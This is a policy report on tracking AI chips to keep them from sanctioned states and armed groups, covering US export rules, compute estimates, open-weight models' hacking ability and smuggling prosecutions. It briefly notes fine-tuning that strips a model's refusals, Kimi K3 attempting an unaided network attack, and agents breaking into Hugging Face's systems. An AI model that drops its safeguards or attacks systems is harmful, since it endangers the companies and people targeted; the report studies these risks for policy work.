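# Tracking AI chips to keep them from rogue states and non-state groups

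## How AI chips are sold, moved and controlled

An AI chip is a processor for training or running large artificial intelligence models. The best-known are made by the American company Nvidia, whose H100, H200 and B300 are used in data centres around the world. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to dozens of other countries, arguing that such chips can help design weapons, plan military operations and monitor populations. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a user or country that the seller's licence or the law does not allow. It is hard to stop, partly because sellers and governments often lose track of a chip soon after its first sale. Proposals for tracking AI chips aim to prevent this through sellers' checks on their customers, reports to governments, registries of individual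 chips, or technical proof of a chip's location.

### From the designer to the second-hand market

Nvidia designs and sells the H100, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures it. TSMC works with chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and components from suppliers such as South Korea's SK Hynix (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* lists three critical inputs to a modern AI chip: logic wafers, which do the computing; high-bandwidth memory, which stores data and feeds it quickly to the computing circuits; and advanced packaging, which joins the pieces into one unit. The chip is easy to document at this stage because Nvidia knows what it ordered and TSMC knows what it made.

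A dishonest designer can still fool a foundry (a factory that makes chips to another firm's design). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, explains that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyse a customer's design file. Even if its engineers can study the file, they may struggle to work out how fast the finished chip will run. They can verify the manufacturing process, and they can establish the number of transistors by talking to the packaging company. But a customer could order a chip just under the 50 billion transistors that then counted as a warning sign, and hire a separate packager to build it into a product over the legal limit. In January 2025 BIS therefore began to require a licence for a much wider class of advanced chips unless an approved or authorised company designs or packages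 them. It also made foundries pass on information about some of their newer customers, so the government receives reports at this early point in the chain.

After packaging, H100s usually go to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, whose machines typically hold eight chips each. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia often negotiate large orders together, so Nvidia at least learns the buyer's name, while other servers pass through several layers of distributors and resellers before reaching end users. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that Nvidia, which expected to sell more than six million AI chips in a year, is several steps away from the end user.

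Each distributor has an invoice and a customer file for its own sale, but nobody has the records for every sale. Daniel Gerkin, a Washington lawyer cited in TechRadar's *China somehow got its hands on advanced Nvidia chips, despite the sanctions*, says it is difficult to track goods from one vendor to the next. Dell responded to reports of diversion by saying that its resellers must obey export controls and that it takes action, up to ending the relationship, when it learns that one of them does not. This policy depends on Dell's ability to detect violations. US regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), but enforcement gaps remain, and C4ADS wants stronger and more consistent verification requirements for intermediaries.

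Data centres hold the most detailed records of how chips are used. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that cloud providers already log what hardware they run, how many chip-hours each customer uses and how much power the machines draw, because they need this information for billing and maintenance. However, providers keep these logs to themselves, and no comparable logs exist for companies that run chips on their own premises. Chips installed in a data centre may also be moved later. Grunewald and Fist describe a case, first reported by The Information, in which a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house H100s for some weeks before they went on to China.

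Chips are hardest to trace in the second-hand trade. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled servers and cards. Some were probably fakes, and they treat the listings mainly as proof that an informal market exists. A buyer there gets a card and perhaps a photograph of it, while the designer's and server maker's records still show the original customer. In the same paper, they urged BIS to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip, which suggests that the agency was not receiving such notices in June 2025.

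### What the law controls

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, whether a sale needs a licence depends on how fast the chip is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. Any one of these factors can be enough to require a licence.

Speed comes first because it decides which chips the rules treat as advanced at all. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP. Chips do most of their AI work by multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations. The formula, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives in words, is:

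TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. If it processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast, its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved. National Law Review lists the same TPP for the H200 and about 54,000 for the newer B300, or 3.4 times as much. Under the rules, the TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656.

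Limits on chip performance encourage companies to design products that fall just under them. The first version of the rule, in October 2022, also covered chips based on how quickly they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Chinese companies could buy lawfully until October 2023. Grunewald and Fist put the H800's generation only 10 to 30 percent behind its unrestricted counterparts in computing performance, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for the V3 and R1 models that drew worldwide attention. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion and added a limit on performance density, which is in effect TPP per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that without this limit, a buyer could get the same computing power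 by combining a larger number of smaller chips.

The rules sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under the 2023 rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send controlled chips to D:5 countries or Macau with a presumption of denial. It applied a presumption of approval to most other countries covered by the rules, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put certain chips for China and Macau under case-by-case review. In November 2026, a further rule added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

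One control on end users is the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, wherever they are. Because names are easy to change, BIS added a test of nationality in 2023. A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence anywhere in the world, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the requirement by ordering through an openly owned subsidiary in Singapore. It may still evade the test by hiding its ownership behind a shell company, which Grunewald and Fist say can be set up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars. Investigators may need years to expose it.

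End-use controls restrict exports based on what the chips will be used for. The 2023 rule, for example, covers chips bound for certain supercomputers or for plants that make advanced semiconductors. Whether these controls apply often depends on what the seller knows, and the regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable. A seller who sees a warning sign must ask about the user, the use and the destination. If the answers don't resolve the doubt, the seller must go to BIS for advice or a licence.

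US export controls reach chips made abroad, such as the H100, which is made in Taiwan, through the foreign direct product rule. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the United States claims authority over an item made entirely abroad, with no American parts, that never enters the country, if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. "Direct product" means the "immediate product" made by using the technology or software, as quoted in Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers it extremely challenging to exceed its chip thresholds without American technology, software and tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip. BIS also controls computers that contain such chips, including servers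 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

American export law continues to apply to the goods as they change hands abroad. Re-exporting them from one foreign country to another can require a licence, and so can transferring them to a new user within the same country. If a Malaysian distributor buys a server assembled by a Taiwanese firm and sells it to a company in Shenzhen, American law applies to that sale even though no American takes part in it. BIS can punish violators effectively when they have a presence in the United States, but Grunewald and Fist write that it has only some ability to intercept shipments and penalise offenders abroad.

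### Three routes to computing power

A user barred by these rules can try to obtain chips by diversion. A diverted chip physically changes hands and carries a serial number, so an inspector who finds it has evidence of the diversion.

With remote access, the user rents time on a chip over a network and the chip stays where it is. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the user as receiving computing power but no commodity, software or technology. For years BIS advised that, for this reason, its regulations did not cover such services. In November 2026 it changed this position for large amounts of computing sold to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Knowing a chip's location does not help against remote access, since the chip is where its owner says it is. The evidence is in the data centre's customer files, including who owns the customer.

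The remaining route is to buy chips that the rules do not cover. The two main kinds available to China's developers have been weaker Nvidia models such as the H20, of which Nvidia reportedly shipped a million to China in 2024, and Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, but by August President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell AI processors to China in return for a share of the revenue. National Law Review describes a variant in which a Chinese company designs its own chip and has a foundry outside China make it. That takes an experienced design team, so it matters far more for China than for a small state or an armed group.

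Lawful routes may well supply more computing power than smuggling does. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1 to 40 percent, and their comparison excludes rented capacity. Even a perfect record of every controlled chip would therefore not have affected most of China's new computing power. The proportions could be quite different for a buyer with no chip industry of its own, but nobody has published a comparable estimate for one.

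### Whom the controls are meant to stop

BIS says its chip controls are meant to keep critical technology from "malicious state and non-state actors" in China and elsewhere. The dangers it names are mostly those posed by a large military power: better design of weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons, faster military planning, and surveillance. The controls are less suited to stopping terrorist or criminal organisations. Such an organisation belongs to no country group, and if it buys through an ordinary company in an unrestricted country, only the end-user and end-use tests can block the purchase. Both depend on someone recognising the buyer.

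"Rogue state" is a political label with no agreed legal definition. It usually means a government under broad sanctions over weapons programmes or support for terrorism, especially North Korea's or Iran's. Critics object that Washington applies the term to adversaries but not to friendly governments that behave similarly, and that it makes rulers who may be calculating sound irrational. The Clinton administration used the term through the 1990s and replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000, but the next administration brought it back. The export rules list countries instead of using the term. Russia is on the same arms-embargo list, and "sanctioned state" is a less disputed description of it.

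Nearly all the published evidence of diversion concerns China, and the main exception is Russia. Bloomberg reported that close to 9,000 AI chips reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Economist names a Mumbai firm, Shreya Life Sciences, that exported $322 million of technology goods to Russia in 2024, many of them Dell servers with Nvidia chips. The United States imposed sanctions on Shreya.

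Only some of the evidence about China applies to smaller buyers. The same gaps in the records exist for them, because a reseller who does not know where its servers went lacks that information whoever the customer is. The estimates of scale do not apply, and neither do some of the detection methods. Grunewald and Fist, for example, base part of their case on Nvidia's exports to Singapore, which came to 18 percent of the company's revenue in 2024, far more than local demand seemed to explain. An order of a few hundred chips for a smaller government would not be noticeable in such a total. The lack of known cases involving North Korea or a terrorist group is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

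### Knowing where chips are, and being able to stop them

Export law provides much of the control over AI chips, through licences, refusals to sell and seizures, but it takes for granted much of the knowledge of chip flows, which comes from records, reports and location information. According to Ansari, the chip controls assume that someone can verify the user and the use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep barred users from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Grunewald and Fist argue that without a clear picture of who is smuggling chips, where and in what quantities, BIS and the chip companies cannot block diversions in advance, punish the people responsible or tell whether the controls work.

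In some respects, the law has made it safer for a seller to do the minimum of checking than to look hard and find something. A company faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, and although BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, it was reportedly reluctant to do so. BIS was in no position to do the checking itself. Its 2024 budget for export enforcement was $55 million, and it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. A Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limit what it can investigate inside China.

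One result was a public disagreement about whether chips were being diverted at all. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that the servers weigh nearly two tons and are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told lawmakers that diversion was "a fact", Quartz reports. Huang's argument about weight holds for a full rack of the newest machines but is weak for single cards, which made up more than half of the listings that Grunewald and Fist found. A shared record of where chips had gone would have settled the disagreement, but neither man could produce one.

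A government can exert some control with very little information. If it cannot tell honest buyers in a country from dishonest ones, it can require a licence for the whole country, though this burdens the honest buyers too. More precise measures require more information, because an official must recognise a front company to refuse it a licence and must know which shipment to seize. Information is also useless without the power to act on it. For example, an inspector who traces a chip to a warehouse in an uncooperative country cannot recover it. The November 2026 rule links information to the power to act in one respect. A chip seller must now obtain evidence of a foreign data centre's checks on its own customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if the data centre cannot or will not supply enough evidence, the seller must resolve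 that doubt before the sale can go ahead.

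## What smaller states and non-state groups need, and how they obtain it

How well chip tracking could work against a smaller buyer depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Eight chips are enough to run a powerful model that someone else trained, or to adapt it to a new purpose, but training a model to match the largest ones takes well over a hundred thousand.

### Training a new model

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by passing huge amounts of text through the chips. Developers measure the work in operations:

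operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that a competent team gets 40 percent of the peak. A run of 90 days lasts 7.776 million seconds, and in that time one H100 performs

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

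Three hypothetical buyers have different numbers of H100s. The smallest has eight, in one server. The next has 750, just under the 12 million TPP threshold in the US rule of November 2026. The largest has 7,984, the number known to have gone from India to Russia in the 2024 shipments. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. Epoch AI's highest published estimate is 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, a figure it labels speculative.

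| H100s | Operations in 90 days | Time to match DeepSeek-V3.2 | Time to match GPT-4 | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 × 10²² | 42 years | 210 years | 5,000 years |
| 750 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 5½ months | 2¼ years | 53 years |
| 7,984 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 15 days | 11 weeks | 5 years |

One server is useless for this purpose. The middle row is more worrying, because DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much better model than GPT-4 and was trained with a fifth of the computing. It scores 146 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation, so 750 chips can train a better model today than they could in 2023, and a threshold that looks safe now may not look safe in three years.

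The table also understates what a buyer needs in some ways. It counts only the run that produced the finished model, and developers use a good deal more computing power on experiments and failed attempts. Reaching 40 percent of peak performance takes engineers who have done it before and fast links between servers. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 750 chips need roughly a megawatt, which a small state could supply without much trouble. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 163,000 H100s and some 200 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station.

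### Running and adapting an existing model

Many developers publish the parameters of their finished models. Anyone with the hardware can download and run such an open-weight model, and running it takes far less than training it did. The chips must above all hold the parameters in memory. A trillion parameters at four bits each (half a byte) take up

10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

A server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory. The rest holds the text that the model is working on.

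The full version of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, barely fits on eight H100s. *Kimi K2.6 REAM-25%*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists its size as about 555 GB and recommends it to owners of eight H100s, who would have 85 GB of memory left for everything else. The page also offers a reduced version of 422 GB that runs on four H200s, with some loss of quality. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide from the project behind vLLM, a popular free program for running models, lists eight H200s or eight H20s for an earlier model in the series. The H20 is slower than the H100 but has more memory, so a chip can fall well below a TPP limit and still be good at running large models.

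The newest open-weight models no longer fit on a single H100 server. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists eight B300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, as the easiest way to run Moonshot's latest model. The H200 configuration in vLLM's *Kimi K3* uses two linked servers. Somebody with one smuggled H100 server therefore can't run Kimi K3 as its developers published it, but can still run models from a year ago. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less.

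A buyer can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen material. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for any one token. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, enough for several thousand books, would take

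6 × 22 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

An eight-H100 server can finish that fine-tuning in about 12 hours. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's original training run took about 36,000 times as much compute. One server lacks the memory to adjust every parameter of a model this large, so the fine-tuner would train a small set of added parameters instead. This is often enough to remove a model's refusals or teach it a narrow skill.

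### What chip controls can still delay

A state or group that can't train a powerful model, and that developers of closed models refuse to serve, can wait for a comparable open-weight model. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January.

The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two sets of tests that included GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, each calling for a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The other test was to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines without help, in 32 steps that would take a human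 expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

It is less clear that the gap is still closing. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking, though it used a different method. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests suggest. This problem probably affects the four-month figure more than AISI's tests, because AISI uses its own tasks.

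The jump in closed models' hacking ability in the spring of 2026 also left open-weight developers further behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers the same simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, the strongest models were able to run code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders and was vulnerable by design. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once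 someone has given it access.

Nobody can recall such a model. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the product, but as AISI points out, publishing the parameters permanently removes these options. Tracking chips would not restore them, because one or two servers are enough to run the model, and an attacker may not need even those. At advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

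Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Even if governments knew where every chip was, people would still disagree about whether developers should publish their models.

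Chip controls could still affect when powerful open-weight models appear. The open-weight models that did best in these tests came from Chinese companies, so controls that slow those companies also delay the models that smaller actors can download. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is. On the assumptions above, about 1,400 H100s could train DeepSeek-V3.2 in 90 days, so a fairly modest amount of smuggling into China could cancel the delay.

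The controls are more effective against projects that need many chips for a long time. A small state needs hundreds or thousands of chips, plus a building and a power supply for them, to train its own model to rival the best, monitor a whole population through cameras and phone records, or run very large military simulations. A purchase of that size is big enough to show up in a record of chip movements.

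The effect of limiting access to chips is harder to judge for biological and chemical weapons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now do better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing protocols. Such advice takes very little computing, so a shortage of chips would hardly hold anyone back, though a lack of materials, equipment or practical skill might. AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other fields, and the wait for an open-weight model with a given biological ability could be longer or shorter than for hacking.

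### The dispute over small numbers of chips

*AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) is mostly about China, but it also made an early case for worrying about small quantities of chips. It argued that rogue states and dangerous non-state actors might build AI systems with dangerous biological, chemical or hacking abilities, in some cases with relatively few chips, because they could fine-tune models bought or stolen from the West. Open-weight models have since made the argument stronger, because in 2026 nobody has to buy or steal a capable model in order to fine-tune it.

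Nvidia says that small numbers of chips do not matter much. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* reports that WireScreen, a firm that researches Chinese companies, reviewed 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025 and found about 500 instances of Chinese military units seeking Nvidia hardware. John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, answered that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the records showed. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* also reports his argument that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre, because data centres are "massive and complex systems" and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products.

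Rizzo's figure is about right for the largest training runs, but "usually" is too strong. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an advanced system when it came out, and by the arithmetic above, a hundred thousand H100s could have trained it in little more than a day. His point about repairs has some merit for a buyer with thousands of chips, because faults are frequent in a cluster that size and one failed chip can halt a training run. It is weaker for a buyer with ten servers, who can strip one for parts.

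The Chinese military's requests suggest that even small numbers of chips are useful. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with Nvidia's A100 to run hashcat, a program that cracks passwords by trying huge numbers of guesses. Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* describes a January 2025 notice in which the logistics department of China's Central Military Commission planned to buy a single server with eight H100s. These requests don't show that the chips were delivered, and some of the records in WireScreen's count date from before the controls began in October 2022. But an army with China's budget would be unlikely to go through a formal purchase for eight chips if it had no use for them.

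The small number of chips needed also makes Grunewald and Aird's study much less reassuring. They thought it about 80 percent likely that smugglers could obtain more than 25,000 chips a year only by buying modest amounts from many distributors or by ordering in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers. They doubted that such smugglers would rely on used chips, and they set aside theft from warehouses and data centres as risky and hard to scale up. A buyer who wants one server can use any of these sources. Grunewald and Aird also gave a 70 percent chance that BIS would suspect smuggling on the scale of 25,000 chips within a year of its starting. The chance must be much lower for a few dozen chips, which even a registry with inspections might not notice were missing.

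### Russia

The 2024 shipments from India are the best-documented purchase of AI chips for a sanctioned state other than China. In *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips*, Lin, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) used records from two trade-data firms, ImportGenius and NBD, to show that Shreya Life Sciences sent 1,111 Dell PowerEdge XE9680 servers to Russia between April and August 2024. Dell fits this model with either Nvidia or AMD chips, but all 998 servers with available specifications had Nvidia H100s. Each server holds eight, which gives the 7,984 chips in the table.

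Whoever received them could therefore have repeated GPT-4's training run in under three months if all the servers were in one place and properly networked, but the trade data doesn't show that they were. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* reports that the buyers were Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC. The Decoder's *Indian company ships $300 million worth of AI servers to Russia* describes both as trading companies, so the servers may have gone on to dozens of users.

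The exporter had little need to hide the shipments. The Decoder notes that India considers the exports legal, although the servers are on American and European lists of restricted goods. Journalists could find the trade records in commercial databases, with the server model and often the chip inside it, but nobody with the power to hold the servers did so before they left India. A requirement to report each resale might have alerted Dell or American officials that a drug company was buying AI servers by the hundred, but stopping a shipment that Indian law allowed would still have required India's help.

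More recent but weaker evidence points to a route to Russia through Malaysia and Hong Kong. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* reports on WireScreen's study of Foshan Runli Technology, which has advertised to Russian customers on Telegram. In September 2026 the company offered one server with eight B300s that it said was in Malaysia. On 12 October it offered 80 such servers, or 640 chips, with a plan to send them to Hong Kong and then on to Russia. Measured by TPP, those 640 chips equal about 2,200 H100s, and if they exist, they could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 within a few months. One server sold for about $1 million on China's grey market in April 2026, so at that price all 80 would cost about $80 million.

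An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has the goods. WireScreen found trade records of Runli sending semiconductors and servers to Russian companies over three years, but the records don't name the maker of the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment held restricted Nvidia chips. One of Runli's customers was PSK Patriot, a St Petersburg electronics company that says it supplies equipment for Russian state defence orders. The European Union sanctioned it in October 2026. The evidence linking the two companies to AI chips therefore comes from the advertisements.

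Russia's weapons provide older and more plentiful evidence. Since 2022, investigators in Ukraine have repeatedly found Western electronic components in Russian missiles and drones. Many are mass-produced parts also used in cars and household appliances. These finds prove that Russia has intermediaries who can get sanctioned electronics into the country. They are much weaker evidence about access to AI servers, which only a handful of companies make and which cost around $270,000 each in 2024, judging by the Indian shipments.

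### North Korea and Iran

North Korea could afford AI chips. According to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), the United States alleges that the country stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. At the grey-market price for B300 servers, that would buy about 2,000 servers, containing 16,000 chips, though the regime has many other uses for the money. The American statement followed a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries set up in October 2024, on North Korea's hacking and its use of IT workers to evade UN sanctions. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) rates the report among the most comprehensive overviews of the country's cyber activities. The report is evidence that North Korea has money and technical skill, but one can't infer from it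 that the country has bought AI chips.

Published evidence of the hardware North Korea actually has is modest. Patrick, in *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, summarises a study by South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, which found North Korean researchers using an Nvidia GeForce card for work on pattern recognition and speech processing. Patrick calls the card the RTX 2700, almost certainly a slip for the RTX 2070, a 2018 gaming card with 8 GB of memory. Even at four bits per parameter, it could hold a model of at most 16 billion parameters. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) that North Korea was "possibly acquiring advanced graphics cards illicitly" to expand its criminal hacking, though these may not be data-centre chips.

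Renting computing power may suit North Korea better than buying chips. DatacenterDynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers* reports an argument that Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies made on the website 38 North. Because sanctions block sales of computer equipment to the country, Kim wants national authorities to work with cloud companies on the risk that North Korea will use their services. The risk is plausible because many North Koreans already do remote work for foreign companies under false names, and someone who can pass a job interview that way can probably open a cloud account too.

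If North Korea buys chips, it will probably use the intermediaries who already supply its weapons programmes. RAND's *North Korea's Black Knights and Dark Networks* mapped the country's sanctions-evasion networks and identified the members whose removal would disrupt them most. Many of these members, especially those in transport and procurement, were not on sanctions lists. A chip seller that checks new customers against those lists could therefore miss some of the most important middlemen.

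Iran is under the same chip controls, and American prosecutors and sanctions officials have repeatedly accused Iranian buyers of using front companies abroad to obtain electronics for drones and missiles. The same companies could order one or two servers without changing their methods much. But this is an inference from how Iran buys other goods, and it is weaker evidence than the customs records for Russia or even the reports of graphics cards in North Korea.

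### Non-state groups

Concern about terrorist and criminal groups rests mainly on what they could do with a few chips. The evidence on how they buy equipment comes from other goods. Armed groups in several wars have built drones from motors, cameras and control boards bought from commercial suppliers, often through middlemen, which shows that non-state groups can run a supply line for electronics across borders. But drone parts are cheap and many are sold openly, whereas an AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a seller who follows the rules will want to know who is buying it.

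A group can avoid that inquiry by breaking into someone else's cloud account. Criminals have for years hijacked companies' accounts and run machines at the owners' expense, often to produce cryptocurrency. An account with access to AI chips can be used in the same way to run an open-weight model. The theft usually comes to light when the owner sees an unusual bill or the provider notices a change in use. As with other remote access, a record of where chips are would not reveal it. Because the account belongs to a legitimate customer, the data centre's customer files would not reveal it either, and only the provider's usage logs would show the intrusion.

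Stolen cloud accounts are a poor way to train a large model. Running hundreds of chips together for months would produce an enormous bill, and the account's owner would probably cut off the thief long before the run finished. Stolen accounts are good enough for a few days of fine-tuning or an attack on a badly defended company.

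## The Super Micro servers and other smuggling prosecutions

Unlike someone who hijacks a cloud account, a buyer who wants the hardware has to get past a seller. American criminal cases contain the most detailed public accounts of how people have allegedly done this. The most prominent case concerns Super Micro Computer (also written Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company with conspiring to send its servers to China. One has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one has not appeared in court, so much of the account is still unproven.

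### The alleged route to China

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the charges against three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

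Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and that they directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the charges, to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. Neither Super Micro nor the defendants had a licence to send them there. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and newer B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

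Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1 or its customers. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the buyer was a company in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving them.

The charges contain two sums that press accounts tend to conflate. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" went to China, but they give a figure for only one diversion, of at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. An eight-chip H100 server cost about $270,000 in the Indian shipments to Russia. At that price, $510 million would buy nearly 1,900 servers, or about 15,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, because B200 servers cost more.

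New US chip rules, announced in January 2025 and due to take effect in May, explain the timing. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, quotes a text message that Liaw allegedly sent to a Company-1 executive: "Let us run fast before May 13!" A rush of orders before a deadline is weak evidence of smuggling, since honest buyers who expect to lose access will hurry too. The growth of Company-1's account was more unusual. The company was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, when it spent $99.7 million, and its total purchases then rose to 25 times that amount.

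### What the inspectors counted

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds removed, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within the company to carry out an audit in late 2024. Chang also allegedly helped to produce false leases showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. A call to the landlord might have exposed the leases as false, if the auditor had found the number independently and the landlord was honest.

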